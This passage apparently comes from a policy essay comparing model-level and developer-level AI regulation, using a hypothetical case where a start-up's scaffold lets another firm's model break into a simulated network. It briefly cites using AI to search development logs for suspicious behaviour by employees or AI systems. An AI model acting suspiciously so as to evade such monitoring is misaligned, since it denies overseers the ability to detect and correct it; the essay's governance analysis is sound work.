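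Scaffolds also improve after a model's release. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods such as better prompts, tools and agent software in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most methods produced gains equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. The models they studied are now old, and some newer ones gain little from elaborate scaffolds, but others, such as Gemma-4-31B, still gain a great deal from a scaffold designed for them.

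System-level rules work well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank is easy to find and its system has a known purpose. But they do little to stop someone who builds an attack tool at home and never registers it. Claude can already design scaffolds for other models, so lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier to building one. If the main worry is deliberate misuse, a model's weights are easier to control than everything people might attach to them.

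Davidson and colleagues' result can also support model-level rules. If testers expect scaffolds to improve, they can set a model's threshold lower to leave a safety margin. This margin is hard to choose because the same scaffold can greatly help one model and hurt another.

### The case for regulating developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that regulation start with the company. The law would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on developing AI, perhaps $1 billion a year. Regulators would then examine how each company runs its business, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about risk.

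The assessment of Anthropic supports this approach. The risk from faster AI research can grow while a company uses a model only internally, so rules that apply when the model goes on sale would miss much of it. Delaying a release doesn't by itself slow that research. Many of the measures in Anthropic's policy for this threshold concern the whole company. They include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

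A spending threshold is also harder to avoid than a compute threshold. A company can adjust a training run to keep a model just under 10²⁶ operations, but it can't easily build leading models without spending a lot. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which addresses another way of avoiding the rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger could miss a small company with a dangerous model. The company might have trained the model cheaply on a larger one's outputs, or specialised in biology and spent far less than $1 billion. Under a developer-level law, regulators would also still need to know what models and systems can do, because that determines which dangers a company's security and decisions should guard against. The trigger is better for choosing which companies to supervise than for deciding which models are safe to release.

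Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. This reasoning supports rules that cover every leading developer. It also suits a company that would rather not pause, so it would be more convincing if Anthropic kept pressing for such rules when they went against its own interests.

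### One scaffold, two companies

Suppose a developer called Larch, with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. In Larch's tests, the model can't break into a simulated company network. Wren, a start-up that sells security testing, then gives the model attack tools, a memory and many attempts, and the resulting system breaks in.

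If the scaffold improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the system performs like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. But the Act counts the compute that Larch used, so the presumption doesn't apply. Larch has only the ordinary duties of a model provider, unless the Commission designates the model because of its capabilities with tools. Designation would place the extra duties on Larch, even though Wren's work improved the system's performance.

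Wren hasn't trained anything, so it doesn't meet the one-third criterion, which here is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Wren would have met the criterion if it had retrained the model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, even if this had improved the model less than the scaffold did. Wren is still the provider of an AI system, but a tool that tests networks with their owners' permission probably isn't in one of the Act's high-risk categories, so its duties would be light.

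California's law doesn't apply to either company, because the model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Larch had used 2 × 10²⁶, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish its framework and a report before release. Wren's discovery wouldn't require a new report, because Larch hasn't released a new or modified model. It also wouldn't be a reportable incident, because the break-in was simulated.

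A policy like Anthropic's would also respond slowly. It requires an extra risk analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A customer's scaffold for an old model meets neither condition, so Larch could wait to analyze it until its next regular risk report, up to six months later.

| Rules | Larch, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Larch, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Wren |
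|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and information for customers, unless the Commission designates the model | Risk assessment and incident reports; under the code, tests with realistic scaffolds and an updated safety report | Light duties as the provider of a system |
| California's SB 53 | None | Published framework, report before release, incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents | None |
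| A policy like Anthropic's | Cover it in the next risk report | Cover it in the next risk report | None |
| A law based on spending | Full duties if Larch spends enough | Full duties if Larch spends enough | None, unless Wren spends as much |

None of these rules clearly requires Wren to tell anyone what it has found. The EU code comes closest to dealing with the discovery, because a material change in how people use a model can oblige its provider to revise the safety report, but the provider has to learn of the change first. Requiring companies like Wren to report such results to the model's developer would burden them little, and it wouldn't require deciding whether the model or the scaffold produced them.

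Larch's possible responses to the report depend on how it released the model. If customers reach the model through Larch's servers, Larch can add a filter, restrict access or watch for similar scaffolds. If it has published the weights, it can warn people and withhold the next version, but anyone who has a copy can still build what Wren built.
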